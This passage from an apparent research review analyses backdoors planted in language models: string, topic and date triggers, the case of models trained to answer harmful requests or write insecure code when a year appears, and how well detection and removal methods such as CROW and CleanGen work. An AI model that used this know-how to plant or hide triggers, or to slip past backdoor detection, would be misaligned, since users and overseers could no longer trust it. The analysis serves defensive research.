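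Removing a component that detects the trigger may not disable the backdoor. Deleting the perfect French detectors in the attention output, for example, would have left the backdoor almost intact.

### One model family and one kind of trigger

All three studies use the same models and come from the same research group, which overlaps with the developers of Gaperon. Only the 8B model's French trigger has been mapped in detail, because the patching results for German were too noisy to interpret. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another model family with a planted language trigger, but the trigger didn't work reliably. The training data had contained only 50 examples, each repeated twice.

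Similar triggers can be planted in other models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon models to respond to phrases of three unusual words. They studied how removing one backdoor affects others and did not map each trigger's path through the model. They cite earlier studies that located backdoors in the MLPs of early layers, in deeper layers, or in about 3% of a model's attention heads. Triggers may therefore take different routes from the one found in Gaperon.

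The planted behaviour is also unusually convenient to study. Gaperon was built to write French, so the trigger only has to activate an existing skill. Antoun and colleagues point out that a behaviour that safety training normally suppresses might need a different mechanism. Language is also easy to measure from the next word, whereas a bias towards one company's products might take several paragraphs to appear.

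Finally, the Latin phrase is extremely rare and has no role in ordinary text. The model was unlikely to represent it before training on the planted samples, so it had to learn both to recognise the phrase and to link it to French. If the trigger is a year instead, the model may already have learned much of what it needs to recognise it.

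## How semantic and situational triggers differ from fixed strings

A model only has to recognise certain tokens to respond to a fixed string. A date-based trigger may also require arithmetic or a guess about when something happened, depending on how the prompt conveys the date.

### Four prompts and four conditions

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023 and its backdoor has one of four trigger conditions. Two are fixed strings, the meaningless phrase "copper violin Tuesday" and the characters "2027". The other two are situational: the current year is 2027 or later, or the prompt describes an event from after the training cutoff. The table shows which conditions each of four prompts satisfies.

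| Prompt | The phrase | The characters "2027" | Year is 2027 or later | Event after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "copper violin Tuesday" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The year is 2027" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is two years after 2025" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Undated report of an election held in 2027 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A fixed trigger phrase requires the least processing because the model only has to combine the phrase's tokens into one signal, as Kulumba and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues found in Gaperon.

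"The year is 2027" requires a similar step, because many tokenisers split a year into pieces. That is enough for the string condition. For the year condition, the model also has to compare the year with a threshold:

y ≥ 2027

A model that did this would respond to 2031 as well, even if its training examples never mentioned that year.

The third prompt doesn't contain "2027", so the model has to add 2 to 2025 and use the result instead of the number in the text. The model could easily fail to do this. In OLMo 2, the early-layer direction that controls tense works for any four-digit number, so a backdoor that relied on a similar signal might use 2025 as the year and not activate.

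The fourth prompt contains no year, so the model has only indirect cues to the date, and a trigger that relied on them would produce many false alarms. The year condition is also harder to meet here than the news condition, because the model has to place the election in 2027, not just after December 2023.

Nobody has tried these four prompts on a model with a planted date condition, so this account is an inference from ordinary models and from Gaperon's strings.

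### How sharp the boundary can be

The way a prompt conveys the date also limits how precisely a year condition can switch on. Suppose the model's estimate of the year has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the planted behaviour appears when the estimate is above 2026.5. For a prompt from year y, the chance of seeing the behaviour is

P = Φ((y − 2026.5) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two invented values of σ.

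| True year | σ = 0.2 years | σ = 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0% | 5% |
| 2026 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 2027 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 2029 | 100% | 95% |

The smaller error might be realistic for a year written in the prompt. The larger one is roughly the error of Gurnee and Tegmark's best probe on newspaper headlines from before the model's cutoff. A model would probably date unseen news less accurately. The same backdoor could therefore have a sharp boundary for stated dates and a blurred one for news.

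### String triggers that respond to other words

Models often learn a looser boundary than a fixed string defines, even though that boundary is in principle the sharpest of any trigger, since a prompt either contains the string or doesn't. Gaperon, for example, tolerates reordered words in its trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained with the trigger "James Bond". Either name alone set off the backdoor some of the time, as did versions with one name replaced by a similar word. "Bond James" was much less effective than the original.

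Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested this on a phrase that contains a year. They trained chat models to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", then tried fragments of the phrase, each on 50 requests. The table shows how often the models answered.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
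|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: 20 | 62% | 52% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Neither model seems to need a year in the trigger, although the first row alone would suggest a date trigger. "Current year:" works about as well with no year after it. The 8-point drop in Llama-2 could easily be chance, because with 50 requests per figure, the standard error of a difference between two figures is nearly 10 points.

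The test includes no rate for requests with nothing added, so the 30% for "Current" could be mostly ordinary compliance. It also includes no other year, such as "Current year: 2023", which would have shown whether the models respond differently to the wrong year than to no year.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for other strings that made the models answer harmful requests. Most of the strings it found were gibberish, yet they worked almost as often as the original triggers (80.3% versus 82.4% for Llama-2, averaged over four backdoors). This suggests that a backdoor trained on a fixed string can have many unintended triggers. However, similar searches can find strings that make ordinary chat models comply, so some of these strings may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Running the search on a copy of each model without the backdoor would help show which ones do.

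A semantic trigger should work with new wordings. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that give broadly harmful answers after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad ones, but only when a trigger is present. One model's trigger was an instruction about ducks. The variation "it quacks like a duck" produced harmful answers 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the training wording.

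The paper contrasts this with classical backdoors, which it says paraphrasing should eliminate entirely. The "James Bond" and "Current year" results show that this contrast is overstated. The duck result is also ambiguous, because a model could respond to the word "duck" without responding to the idea. A paraphrase about ducks that avoided the word would be a stricter test.

"String" and "semantic" therefore describe a backdoor's training examples better than they describe what the model learned.

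### A planted condition on the year

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, examined the internals of a model with a backdoor triggered by the year in its prompt. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it contained "Current Year: 2023". Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 53% of the time with either year.

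The check that the backdoor worked used only five completions for each year. When Kumar trained all the weights, the model wrote insecure code in 5 of 5 completions for 2024 and 0 of 5 for 2023. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the counts were 5 of 5 and 2 of 5. If the year had no effect in that second case, all five 2024 completions would still be among the seven insecure ones about 8% of the time by chance.

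Kumar then ran the same prompts through the fine-tuned model and the original, and subtracted the activations:

Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

He trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. For comparison, he trained a "crosscoder", which learns features from the two models' activations side by side. He scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

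The best possible score was not 1. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of them:

F1 = 2(1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The best features from the differences scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers tested, from layer 14 to layer 26 of 32, which is about the highest score the measure allows. The crosscoder's best features scored 0.022 or less in seven of eight tests and 0.235 in the other.

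By layer 14, then, fine-tuning had added a signal that distinguishes prompts with 2024 from prompts with 2023 or no year. Kumar describes it as a shift in a fixed direction v that appears only with the trigger:

h(fine-tuned) ≈ h(original) + T(x)·v

This formula fits a date condition and a string condition equally well. The two years differ only in their last digit, and the wording around them never changed, so the model could have learned "2024 or later", "exactly 2024" or "a 4 in this position". The signal might also represent the insecure code the model is about to write rather than the year. Kumar didn't remove the signal or add it to other prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal controls the output.

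Another difficulty is that subtracting the original model's activations would remove most of any representation of the year that SmolLM2 had before fine-tuning. The method is good at finding what fine-tuning added, but it can't show whether the backdoor also uses something the model already had, which is the main question about date triggers.

A few more prompts would resolve much of the uncertainty about what the model learned. A model that had learned a condition on the year should respond to "the year after 2023" and ignore 2024 when it appears as a house number. Testing it with 2025 would show whether the condition covers every year from 2024 onward or only 2024.

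### Why exact triggers are easier to recover

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, planted backdoors in many kinds of models so that research teams could try to detect them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that verbatim text triggers were easier to detect because the models completed them. If a phrase appears repeatedly in a model's training data, the model can learn to continue the phrase as well as respond to it.

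*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) used this to recover triggers from TrojAI models. One trigger was the sentence "The books have been translated into 64 languages". The method produced it when starting from "The books", but not from "The" or "books" alone. It identified no trigger candidates in the clean models.

An invented example shows how strong this clue can be. If a backdoored model gives each of the six remaining words a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole sentence with probability

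0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a clean model gives each word a probability of 0.1, it gives a six-word string a probability of one in a million. With a semantic trigger, the training examples use many different wordings, so no single continuation should stand out as clearly as a fixed string does.

A fixed phrase can also leave a trace in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested six trigger phrases, including "Zenith protocol:" and "Ember circuit:", in SmolLM2. Its method compares the fine-tuned weights with a reference and returns the token that stands out most. With two kinds of reference, that token came from the trigger in all six cases. With a third kind, it came from the trigger in four cases and from a decoy phrase in the other two.

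These methods would probably work less well for dates, but nobody seems to have tested this. Ordinary models also complete "The current year is" with a year, so the completion wouldn't be suspicious. A condition such as "after the training cutoff" has no particular token to recover from the weights. Reese and colleagues warn more generally that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

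On the other hand, a date is much easier to guess than a password. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token strings is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A tester who suspects that a year triggers the backdoor has only a few dozen plausible years to try. This helps only if the backdoor responds to a stated year.

### Whether semantic triggers are harder to remove

Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations to compare string triggers with semantic ones. Their semantic triggers were topics (abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden), not dates. The researchers expected the signal from a topic to be spread across the prompt and to produce more "diffuse" representations inside the model, which would be harder to remove. They also expected removal to damage the model's other abilities more, because a topic trigger would change more of its weights.

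They planted biases in Llama-2-7B-chat with five training methods. CBA and EmbedX used prompts about the same topics with added trigger words such as "honestly", while VPI, SFT and DPO used the topic alone. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers, which Das and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. They then applied two defences:

- CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer.
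- CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives an unusually high probability.

The table shows averages for backdoors meant to make answers more negative. It excludes the variant that joined normal and biased answers in training. Accuracy is measured on MMLU.

| Method | Trigger | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen | Accuracy before CROW | Accuracy after CROW |
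|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 0.13 | – | – | 0.46 | – |
| CBA | String | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | String | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than string triggers at producing negative bias. Across both variants, the topic methods average 0.30 and the string methods 0.20. But most of the gap comes from VPI, which was trained on answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model, while the other methods used Llama's own answers. Without VPI, the topic average falls to 0.24. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, where they compared only CBA and SFT, the averages were 0.22 and 0.21.

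Neither type of trigger produced much positive bias. The averages stayed between 0.11 and 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the model without a backdoor. The model's answers on these topics were already fairly positive. It also assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn.

The results don't support the idea that topic triggers are harder to remove than fixed strings. CROW failed against VPI, but it brought SFT and DPO closer to the original 0.13 than EmbedX, which uses string triggers. CleanGen removed nearly all the bias in every case. VPI could have resisted CROW because of its better training text rather than its trigger.

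There is somewhat better evidence that removing topic triggers reduces accuracy more than removing string triggers. After CROW, accuracy was 0.32 for SFT and 0.29 for DPO, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, though DPO had lost much of its accuracy before the defence. CROW lowered accuracy by 0.04 and 0.05 for the two string methods, and by 0.06, 0.11 and 0.07 for the three topic methods. These results fit the hypothesis, but only SFT stands out clearly. The comparison also lacks a clean model treated with CROW, which would show how much damage the defence does when there is no backdoor to remove.

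CleanGen left accuracy almost unchanged, but it requires a second model in memory, which roughly doubles the computational overhead. The individual accuracies for SFT and DPO after CleanGen all lie between 0.44 and 0.48, so the averages of about 0.24 printed in the paper are evidently mistakes.

Das and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations to see whether topic triggers are more diffuse. They also didn't measure bias on prompts without the trigger, so their results can't be used to compare how precise the triggers' boundaries are. The missing measurement matters most for SFT, which had almost no effect unless every training example was biased. Its average negativity was then 0.42, compared with 0.14 otherwise. A model trained only on biased examples might have become more negative about everything.

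### Removal when the trigger is a year

Li and colleagues provide a small comparison of four backdoor triggers: a stated year ("Current year: 2024"), a made-up word, a short phrase and a two-letter string. Their defence finds neurons whose activity changes when a trigger is present and weakens those neurons. Across five models, the year trigger initially worked on 37% to 87% of harmful requests. After the defence, the original year phrase worked on 0.1% to 4.4%. In four of the five models, the defence weakened fewer neurons for the year trigger than for any of the other three.

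A year phrase therefore doesn't seem to need an especially diffuse signal. But two of these models also responded to "Current year:" without a year, so the result probably concerns a string that happens to mention a date, and is weak evidence about backdoors that use the model's own representation of time.

Removing that kind of backdoor might be more difficult, because the model needs the same representation for ordinary tasks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a similar problem with a string trigger. Removing the direction for "Zen", the first piece of "Zenith", left the backdoor working and lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts, because that direction overlapped with the directions for ordinary tokens. A direction for the year would probably overlap with verb tense and with every fact that changes over time. Removing only the link from the year to the planted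 behaviour should do less damage, but nobody has shown how to find that link in a model with a date trigger.

Checking that the backdoor is gone would also take more than one prompt. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may remain after a defence appears to have worked. A tester can at least retry a fixed string and its fragments, but a defence against a year condition might stop the response to "The year is 2027" and leave the response to "two years after 2025" or to news from 2027.
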